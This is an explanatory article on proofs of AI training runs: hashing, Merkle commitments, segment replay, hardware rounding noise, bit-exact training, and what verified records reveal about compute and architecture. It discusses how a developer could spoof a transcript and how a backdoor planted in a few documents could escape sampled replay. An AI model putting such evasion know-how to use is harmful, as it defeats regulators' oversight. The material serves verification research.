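# What a proof of a training run can show about a model: architecture, loss, compute and training data

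## What is a proof of a training run?

A proof of a training run is evidence that an AI developer gives an outsider to support claims about how it trained a model. The claims might concern how much computing the training used, what text the model learned from, or the training method. The outsider might be a regulator, a customer, or a government that has signed a treaty with the developer's government. At present, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the models that took the most computing to train, but enforcement relies on what those developers report about themselves, as *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out.

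"Proof" is a loose term here. Some of the evidence is mathematical proof, but much of it is closer to an audit, with records and a set of tests that a false record would probably fail.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The architecture specifies the number of layers in that function, their sizes, and the operations in each. The weights are the function's adjustable numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Before training starts, the weights are random and the model's predictions are useless.

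Training repeats one small operation, called a step, a great many times. The training program draws a batch of text from the training data, and the model predicts each next token in it. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program averages the loss over the batch and computes the gradient, which shows for each weight how a small change would raise or lower that average. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

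new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. It is one of the run's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. For large models, developers use refinements of this rule in which a component called the optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that the developer can resume training after a crash. Checkpoints are large, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone at about 810 gigabytes.

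The training described so far is pretraining, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) sums up as training a predictor on a very large corpus. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the program rewards the model for good answers, and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Claims about loss should distinguish the two stages, because pretraining loss does not depend on the second (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

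### Why the finished weights are not enough

Someone who has a model's final weights cannot tell from them how the model was trained. A file of 405 billion numbers contains no list of training documents and no count of training steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the paper that opened this line of research, started from this problem. Once a developer had released a model's final weights, the developer had no way to prove that they came from a training run at all.

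Even a full release of code and data does not prove that a given set of weights came from them, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out. An outsider could try to repeat the run, but for the largest models this costs too much, and two runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same weights. Chips add up long columns of rounded numbers in slightly different orders, and the tiny differences grow from step to step. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same starting weights and the same order of batches can lead to vastly different final weights on different processors.

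Working backwards from a model's weights gives only limited information about its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that picks documents out of a large corpus until a model trained on them performs close to the original. These documents are a good substitute for the original fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), but they are not a record of what the developer used. Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, proved that under certain conditions two different datasets lead to exactly the same set of possible models. Under those conditions, no study of the weights could settle which dataset the developer used.

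The evidence therefore has to come from the run itself.

### From ownership disputes to rules on training

Jia and colleagues had two problems in mind, and neither was regulation. One was theft: two parties claim the same model, and an arbiter must decide who trained it. The other was outsourced training, where a model's owner pays strangers to do part of the work and wants to know that they did it. Their solution turns the unpredictability of training into an asset. The party that did the work passed through a long series of intermediate weights that nobody could have guessed in advance, and a thief who copied only the final weights does not have them. The trainer saves some of these checkpoints, along with the batches and settings that connect them, and the arbiter recomputes a few of the steps. Jia and colleagues wanted checking to cost no more than training, and faking to cost no less:

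expected cost of checking ≤ expected cost of training ≤ expected cost of faking

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to rules on large training runs. It drew on nuclear inspection, where inspectors have to establish whether centrifuges are making reactor fuel or bomb material, since the same machines can make either. Shavit calls the party that trains the model the Prover and the party that checks its claims the Verifier. The Verifier may be a government overseeing domestic companies, or a foreign government or international body overseeing a treaty. Shavit assumes that the Prover would gain from breaking the rules but will only do so if it can still appear to comply.

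This makes the problem much harder than an ownership dispute. A model thief lacks the true record and wants to avoid the cost of training. A Prover who has broken a rule has the true record, knows exactly which parts need changing, and may be willing to spend more on a false record than the run itself cost, because a forbidden model could be worth double the cost of training it.

The record in question is the training transcript. Shavit writes it as T = {M, D, W}:

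- M is the information needed to reproduce the run: the hyperparameters, the loss function, and the seed that determines the program's random choices.
- D is the training data, batch by batch and in order. The order counts because the same documents in a different sequence produce different weights.
- W is the series of checkpoints saved along the way.

A spoofed transcript is one that differs substantially from the true one in its data or its settings. If the Verifier can rule that out, a lot becomes checkable. Shavit lists these properties:

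- the total compute used in training
- properties of the training data, such as whether it includes code for exploiting security flaws
- properties of the hyperparameters, such as the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning
- the finished model's performance on benchmarks, including after further training on a particular task
- combinations of these, for example a rule that a model with more than X operations of reinforcement learning on code must not exceed a score of Y on certain tests

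On this basis, governments could require developers to report large runs, seek approval for some of them, or add safety measures to models that would otherwise be prone to accidents.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A transcript contains nearly everything an AI company keeps secret, so in Shavit's scheme the Prover first hands over only fingerprints of it. The files themselves stay private until a later check on computers that both sides trust.

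The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. The Prover can send the hash now and the file later, and the Verifier hashes the file when it arrives. If the two strings match, this is the file the Prover had when it sent the hash.

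A training set may hold billions of documents, and the Prover will not want to hand over all of them to prove something about one. A Merkle tree makes this unnecessary. In the following example, the four documents are A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function.

1. The Prover hashes each document, which gives H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Call the results AB and CD.
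3. It joins AB and CD and hashes once more. The result is the root, and the Prover sends only this to the Verifier.

Suppose the Verifier later asks to see document C. The Prover supplies C itself, the hash H(D), and the string AB. The Verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the outcome with the root it received at the start. If they match, C was in the committed set, in that position and with that exact wording. The Verifier has not seen A, B or D. (If a hidden document is short enough to guess, the Verifier could hash its guesses and compare, so a careful Prover mixes a secret random number into each document first.)

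The method scales well because doubling the number of documents adds only one string to the answer. For a set of a billion documents, the Prover sends about 30 strings, which total less than a kilobyte. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that handles checkpoints in a similar way. It cuts each large block of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the training chips, and then hashes the list of results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover publish one combined fingerprint of the architecture, the dataset and the random starting weights before training begins.

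The Prover can also commit to the order of events by linking hashes in a chain, where each new entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an early entry then invalidates every later one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a ledger, in which each entry contains the batch, the validation results and a commitment to the weights. The paper acknowledges that the ledger does not prove the training was done correctly.

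A hash stops the Prover from changing its claim later, but like any commitment, it doesn't show that the claim was true in the first place. The Prover can easily compute a Merkle root over a billion harmless documents without training on them, so the root is no evidence that it did.

### Three forms of evidence

Researchers have proposed three main ways to connect the committed files to a real run.

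The first is a transcript that the Verifier checks by re-running parts of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the Prover discloses its data, code and checkpoints to a Verifier it trusts to keep them secret. The Verifier then re-runs selected segments and applies further tests.

Another kind of proof is a chain of fingerprints recorded during training. In Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), a program running alongside the training signs a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch at each update, and replays a few randomly chosen updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, far smaller than the largest in use.

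The last is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement need not be about training. For example, the system in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves what loss a committed checkpoint reaches on texts that an auditor picks after the commitment, but not how the checkpoint was produced.

### Authenticity, property, inference

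An argument from a training record to a conclusion about a model has three steps, and it pays to keep them apart.

1. **Authenticity.** The record describes the run that really took place.
2. **Property.** Someone reads or computes a fact from the record, such as the final loss or the share of the data that is computer code.
3. **Inference.** Someone draws a conclusion from that fact, for instance that the model is dangerous or that the developer kept to an agreement.

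Public debate often starts at the second step. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The calculation may be sound, but it depends on OpenAI's numbers, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have neither the base models nor the codebase.

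The opposite case, where the first two steps are solid and the third is weak, is easier to overlook. Compute is an example. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well over that threshold. Another Prover might have an authentic record from which the Verifier correctly counts 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The record and the count would be solid, but the third step, deciding what follows from the count, would still be weak.

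If the record covers all the training that went into a model, its FLOP count is almost enough to determine whether the model falls under the EU's presumption, because that rule is based on FLOP. But we can infer very little from the count about whether the model is dangerous.

One reason is that training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now would match one trained with between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Because that range is so wide, capability is hard to infer from a FLOP count. Data makes a large difference too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets and with public recipes from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better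 data between 2019 and 2025 improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. These were tiny runs scored on fairly easy tests, so the exact factors may not carry over to large models. Still, two runs with identical and authentic FLOP counts can clearly produce models of quite different ability.

Other reasons lie outside the run. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason at length or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can sample repeatedly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and so gains abilities with a fraction of the usual compute. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the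 compute of pretraining.

A regulator can still sensibly use the compute count to decide which models deserve a closer look, because among runs of the same year with similar methods, more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But a better audit of the record would not make compute a more reliable guide to what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about treaties. Even after robust verification that a model took fewer than X operations to train, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger the treaty is about. Shavit likewise warned that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to loss, do not reliably predict what a model will be able to do. This is a good argument for the combined rules on Shavit's list. An authentic transcript includes the final weights, so the Verifier can test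 the model's abilities directly instead of estimating them from the size of the run.

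## How can a Verifier tell whether the record is genuine?

Repeating every training run in full takes too much computing power to be a routine check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* points out that a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Segment replay needs less, because the Verifier re-runs only a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints the Prover reported.

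### Replaying one segment

A replay goes as follows.

1. The Prover commits to the full transcript.
2. The Verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints. Call the earlier one W₀ and the later one W₁.
3. On a trusted cluster, the Verifier loads W₀ together with the optimizer's state. It runs the declared code on the declared batches, in the declared order, with the declared seeds and hyperparameters. Call the resulting weights Ŵ₁.
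4. The Verifier measures how far Ŵ₁ is from W₁.

A set of weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The distance ‖a − b‖ between two points is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

A raw distance of, say, 0.2 is hard to interpret, because weights move a long way in some segments and hardly at all in others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* therefore divides it by the distance that the weights travelled:

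reproduction error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ ÷ [ ( ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ ) / 2 ]

The numerator is the gap between the replayed endpoint and the reported one. The denominator is the average of how far the weights moved in the replay, ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖, and how far the Prover reports they moved, ‖W₁ − W₀‖. If the weights moved about 10 units in each case and the endpoints are 0.2 apart, the error is about 0.02. A perfect match gives 0, and the maximum is 2, when the replay and the reported segment went in exactly opposite directions.

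The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance ε. In the paper, an honest segment need only pass with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is small, because hardware adds some noise. A pass means the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the other, to within ε.

Replaying a segment can be a sensitive test. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment's data. The replay ended noticeably further from the reported checkpoint than repeated honest runs ended from each other.

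### Why two honest runs differ

Even if the Prover was honest and the Verifier uses the same code, data and seeds, the two results will usually differ slightly, because chips round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) includes an example in 32-bit precision. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.200000002980, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, and then −0.1, gives 0.200000017881.

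A training step contains a huge number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU, the chip most developers train on, splits each sum among many parallel threads. Different GPU models split the sum differently, so they add the terms in different orders. The order also changes when the developer uses more or fewer GPUs for the same work.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why the same computation can give different results on different hardware. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different platforms. Most training software has a "deterministic mode", but this only makes a computation repeatable on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues call a computation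 "reproducible" only if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware.

By the end of training, the differences between GPU types are easy to see. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed, data order and software, and with deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs on the same GPU type gave identical results, but models trained on different types had accuracies ranging from 89.9% to 90.7% and gave quite different predictions for the same image.

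Newer number formats save developers time and memory in training by using fewer bits per number, but they make results even harder to repeat. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a language model's predicted tokens changed when the model was split over four GPUs instead of two. With a 4-bit format, 18 times as many changed as with the usual 16-bit format.

So the Verifier needs a tolerance ε, which is hard to choose because honest Provers fail if it is too small, and a false segment can pass as noise if it is too large.

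One solution is to measure the noise and use it to set the limit. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran honest replays on ten GPUs, recorded how much the gradients differed, and set the limit from those records. They compare gradients because later operations in a training step can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. With fixed training settings, the rate of false rejections stayed below 0.5%. When they reused the same limit with other datasets and GPUs, the rate reached 1.1% at worst. Random checks of this kind added 14.3% to the computation required. Su and colleagues designed the scheme for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, and it catches only deviations visible in the gradients.

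### Removing the difference with a rounding log

Srivastava and colleagues tried to get rid of the noise altogether. Their method has four parts:

1. The Prover computes with 64-bit numbers although the model needs only 32-bit ones. Disagreements between chips then begin in the last digits of the longer numbers.
2. After each layer's computation, the Prover rounds the results to 32 bits. This usually deletes the disagreement.
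3. Occasionally it doesn't, because the two chips' values lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns a tiny difference into a difference of 1. For values near a boundary, the Prover therefore logs whether it rounded up or down.
4. The Verifier repeats the training on its own chips and consults the log. Where its own rounding went the other way, it switches to the Prover's choice.

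Srivastava and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, which they trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. They used the NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti in every combination of Prover and Verifier, and the weights matched exactly each time. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the Prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the Verifier. The compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. Almost all of the log was unnecessary because the Verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

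Exact agreement also simplifies the comparison, because identical weights have identical hashes and the two sides can compare Merkle roots instead of huge files. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint. In this scheme the Verifier re-runs the entire training, but the same logs would work for replaying single segments.

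The log gives the Prover a little freedom, because the Verifier copies the Prover's choices near the boundaries. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a particular hidden behaviour, since every available choice still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work, along with training distributed over many chips. Leaving out distributed training is a serious limitation, because developers train all large models this way.

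### Bit-exact training at larger scale

Two projects from 2026 get exact agreement without a log. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They rewrote the basic operations so that every supported chip adds in the same fixed order, and they made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can repeat a single step of the 48-GPU run on one ordinary computer and check the result against a published hash.

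Training ran 5 to 7 times slower than with standard software. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic to avoid an even bigger slowdown, and the final training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit comparison run. No developer of a leading model is likely to accept drawbacks like these voluntarily.

Rhyner and colleagues found a more efficient method for 4-bit training. If no rounding happens inside a sum, the order of the additions doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter when you add prices in whole cents. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that 99.2% of the sums tested fitted into the chip's normal 32-bit accumulator without rounding. Their system, CertiSum, detects sums that are certain to be exact and sends the others to slower routines.

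AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights and optimizer states over 200 steps of training a model with 8 billion weights. On larger inputs, guaranteeing identical results made each step of 4-bit training take 12% to 61% longer, but it was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. Although the test was short, longer runs should also match, because the exactness follows from a proof about the arithmetic, given some assumptions about the chips. It is less clear whether the overhead stays this low on clusters of thousands of chips.

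The overhead is much lower if the Verifier can copy the Prover's set-up. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a widely used training library. That mode guarantees the same result only on the same type of chip and with the same division of work among chips. To replay even one segment of a large run exactly, the Verifier would in practice need a cluster as big as the Prover's. Exactness across different set-ups is therefore worth some extra overhead.

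Developers also have their own reasons to want bit-exact reproducibility. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults that would otherwise corrupt weeks of training unnoticed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models "a tractable engineering problem". Its evidence comes mainly from running finished models, which is easier to reproduce than training, but CertiSum suggests that reproducing training is becoming tractable too.

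If training is bit-exact, the Verifier can set the tolerance to zero. Any mismatch then means either the transcript is wrong or the hardware made an error.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the Verifier replays r of them, chosen at random. Suppose also that a replay always exposes a false segment. Each replay misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so all r of them miss with probability (1 − f)^r. The chance of a catch is therefore

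1 − (1 − f)^r

| Share of segments that is false | 10 replays | 100 replays | 300 replays | 3,000 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/f replays. (The formula is slightly pessimistic for short runs, because a Verifier who never picks the same segment twice does a little better.)

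As the table shows, replay works well against lies that affect many segments and badly against lies that affect few. A Prover who used undeclared data throughout the run has falsified most of the segments, so a few replays will probably expose the lie. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input) is much harder to find because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, it takes only a few documents, which could all be in a single segment. If the run has 1,000 segments, ten replays have a 1% chance of including that one. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

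How much training the Verifier must repeat in 300 replays depends on how many segments the Prover divided the run into. With 1,000 segments, the Verifier has to repeat 30% of the training. With 100,000, it repeats only 0.3%, but the Prover must store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone would fill 81 petabytes.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) cut the Prover's storage by a factor of 5 to 17. After each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the Prover commits to all the epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root. A random draw then selects the segments the Verifier will check, and the Prover deletes the rest. Language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so the Prover would have to commit more often, perhaps every day. Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme only on tiny networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights,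 where the catch rate roughly matched the formula.

The formula holds only if the Prover can't predict the draw. Nguyen and colleagues propose to take the randomness from something that doesn't exist yet when the Prover commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. They also warn against fixing the total number of draws and revealing them epoch by epoch, because a Prover who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

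The Verifier can also use test results to choose which segments to replay. In the protocol of *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, it first runs low-compute tests on every segment. It looks for sudden jumps in the weights or the validation loss, and for signs that the model has not memorised the data it supposedly just saw. It then replays the segments that look odd, plus some chosen at random. The random ones are still necessary because, if every segment contained undeclared data, none would stand out.

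More replays also produce more false alarms. If each honest segment has a 0.5% chance of failing, an honest Prover has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 replays. When a segment fails, the Verifier should therefore replay it more times to check whether the reported checkpoint really is an outlier before accusing the Prover of lying.

### Why a consistent record can still be false

A transcript can pass every possible replay and still give a false history. In the simplest case, a Prover claims that the finished weights were the random starting weights and that no training took place. The Verifier then has no training steps to replay, so no check fails. A Prover might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the previous one ended, so that none of them exceeds a limit on compute.

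So the Verifier needs more than a record that is consistent with the weights. It needs some assurance that no other plausible record is consistent with them too. Shavit calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and defines it for a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure by which the Prover trains and reports, and V is the Verifier's procedure for checking. The pair has to meet these conditions:

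- V accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- V takes at most J time.
- Nobody has a method that starts from the true transcript, takes less than F time, and produces a spoofed transcript that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

A good protocol has a small J and a very large F. Small differences from the true transcript don't count as spoofing, so a Prover could leave out a few documents. Even a protocol that met the definition could therefore miss a small backdoor.

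In the plainer version given by *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the Prover must show that its transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the weights observed on its chips. The Verifier needs something from the real run to compare the transcript with, so in Shavit's design each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.

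Shavit suggested two restrictions on how the Prover may train, but did not solve the problem. The starting weights must come from a public random-number generator and a short seed, which rules out both of the false histories above. Where possible, the Prover must also commit to its data and hyperparameters before training starts. It doesn't know the final weights then, so it can't prepare a false record that leads to them.

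### Deriving the seed from the dataset

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* combines the two ideas by computing the seed from the data itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The Prover picks s_rand, a 32-bit random number, so that it can train more than once on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the documents. The last documents in that order can serve as the validation set, which keeps the Prover from hand-picking an easy one.

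To check the starting weights, the Verifier hashes the documents, recomputes s, runs the generator, and compares the output with the recorded weights, which requires no training. To check the order, the Verifier runs a statistical test of whether each checkpoint fits the documents assigned to its segment better than documents from elsewhere in the run.

Suppose the Prover trained on some forbidden documents and wants to report the same run without them. Removing even one document completely changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the remaining documents. The Prover's existing checkpoints therefore don't fit the new record. The Prover also can't easily write special documents that push the weights towards a chosen point, because it must fix the documents before it knows which weights they will update.

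The Prover could still try different values of s_rand, hoping that honest training on the reported dataset happens to end at the weights it already has. Each attempt requires a full training run, and the search would arguably be hopeless anyway. The units within a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ such arrangements. If you rearrange the starting weights, training ends at the same final weights, rearranged in the same way. All arrangements of the starting weights are equally likely, so training can end at an astronomical number of equally likely points, and the Prover needs it to end near one particular point.

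The paper calls this argument informal. It works only if the rearranged endpoints are far apart, which nobody has proved for large models. It fails for the simplest models, which have a single linear layer, because their training ends near the same weights wherever it starts.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, is a bigger practical problem. The model generates much of its own training data during this stage, so the Prover can't hash it in advance, and according to the paper the protocol does not apply. If data arrive in instalments, the Prover could derive a new seed from each instalment before training on it, as long as the instalments are too large for the Prover to try different orders until one suits it. This may help when a model produces many answers before learning from them, but nobody has shown that it works.

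Replaying reinforcement learning is also harder, because the Verifier has to regenerate the model's answers as well as the weight updates. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the generation and training software produce bit-for-bit identical results, which would remove one obstacle.

### Why nobody has proved the method secure

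Published attacks defeated the first Proof-of-Learning schemes with false records that took less computation to produce than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded that an improved scheme can't come with a mathematical guarantee until researchers understand much better how neural networks learn.

Part of the difficulty is noise. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any share of honest steps the Verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. But nobody knows how to calculate this tolerance, since the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. There is also a largest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below a chosen rate. If that is smaller than the tolerance honest runs need, no tolerance meets both goals. Fang and colleagues found that scaling the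 tolerance to the size of each training step stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future attacks.

Replaying some of the training steps doesn't prove that the rest are valid unless an error in any step would also show up in the replayed ones. Researchers don't know how to choose steps that guarantee this, or whether a small set of them exists. The original scheme replayed the steps with the largest weight changes, so a Prover who knows this rule can influence which steps the Verifier checks. Random sampling avoids this weakness, but it gives a probability rather than a proof.

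The most fundamental gap is the possibility of shortcuts. A guarantee would require showing that someone who knows the final weights can't construct a valid path to them with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues reduce this to open problems in learning theory. Shavit's Prover is in an even stronger position to find a shortcut, because it knows the whole true path as well as the final weights.

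The bit-exact work of 2026 allows a tolerance of zero, so a false step can't pass as noise. If Verifiers together replay every step, they don't need a representative sample either. They would still have to rule out a second dataset that really does lead to the same weights, and the best argument against one, about seeds and rearranged units, is unproven. This risk looks much smaller than that of a loose tolerance or a thin sample. For most purposes a full bit-exact replay would be very strong evidence, but no developer has yet offered one for a leading model.

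Until then, Verifiers will have to rely on tests that nobody can prove are sufficient. Shavit argues that these may still deter cheating, because the Prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will run. A Prover that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply has to consider tests it doesn't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise keeps secret some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

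## What does the proof show about the model's architecture and weights?

Once a Verifier accepts a transcript as authentic, it can read the architecture almost directly from the training code and the weights from the checkpoints. The Verifier will find it harder to determine how the model behaves, or whether a model that people are using is the one in the transcript.

### What the Verifier can read from the record

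Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An authentic record gives the Verifier:

- The types and sizes of the layers. In Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues released with its full training record, attention has 16 parallel units called heads. Most layers can look back only 512 tokens, but every fifth layer and the last one can look back over the whole text.
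- The total number of weights, also called parameters. Of Open-1B's 1.61 billion, 1.08 billion are outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers.
- The number of weights active per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion weights per token, but Scout has 16 experts and Maverick has 128, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).
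- The numerical precision. Llama 3.1 405B computed mostly with 16-bit numbers but added up its gradients in 32 bits.
- The optimizer and its settings. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names the optimizer AdamW. The learning rate rose to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 8,000 steps and then followed a schedule that lowered it to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1.2 million steps.
- The weights at each checkpoint, which for Open-1B means every 100 steps.

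Users of closed models ordinarily know none of this.

### Why replay tests the declared architecture

A Prover might declare a smaller or simpler model than the one it trained. Segment replay is a good test for this because even a single training step runs the whole declared model forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient. If the declared code lacks a layer or uses a wrong operation, the gradient differs and the replay doesn't reproduce the next checkpoint.

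*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how precisely such a test can locate an error. Its method was designed for a different situation, in which a client pays two companies to run the same training and gets two different results. The method treats a training step as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, whose outputs feed into later operations.

1. As in the rounding-log method, the companies use hashes to find the first checkpoint that differs. They re-run the stretch before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single step.
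2. Each company hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. They look for the first operation where the hashes differ.
3. A referee recomputes that one operation to see who is right.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each company repeats less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. A Verifier could use the same search to find out after a failed replay whether the declared code is wrong or a chip made an error. The search requires bit-exact training, since otherwise the hashes would differ at nearly every operation.

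The Prover should also commit to the code in advance. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the Prover hashes the training algorithm before the run, and the Verifier rejects the record if the updates come from any other algorithm.

Replay tests the code, but not the Prover's description of it. If the Prover states that the model has 126 layers, somebody still has to confirm that by reading the code or running a program that reads it. (A Prover that wants to keep the architecture private needs cryptographic methods instead.) Replay also tests only what affects the weight updates. For example, a rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities may play no part in pretraining, in which case replay wouldn't reveal a false statement about it.

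### Counting the weights of Llama 3.1 405B

The number of weights follows from the sizes of the layers. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, represents each token by 16,384 numbers, and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

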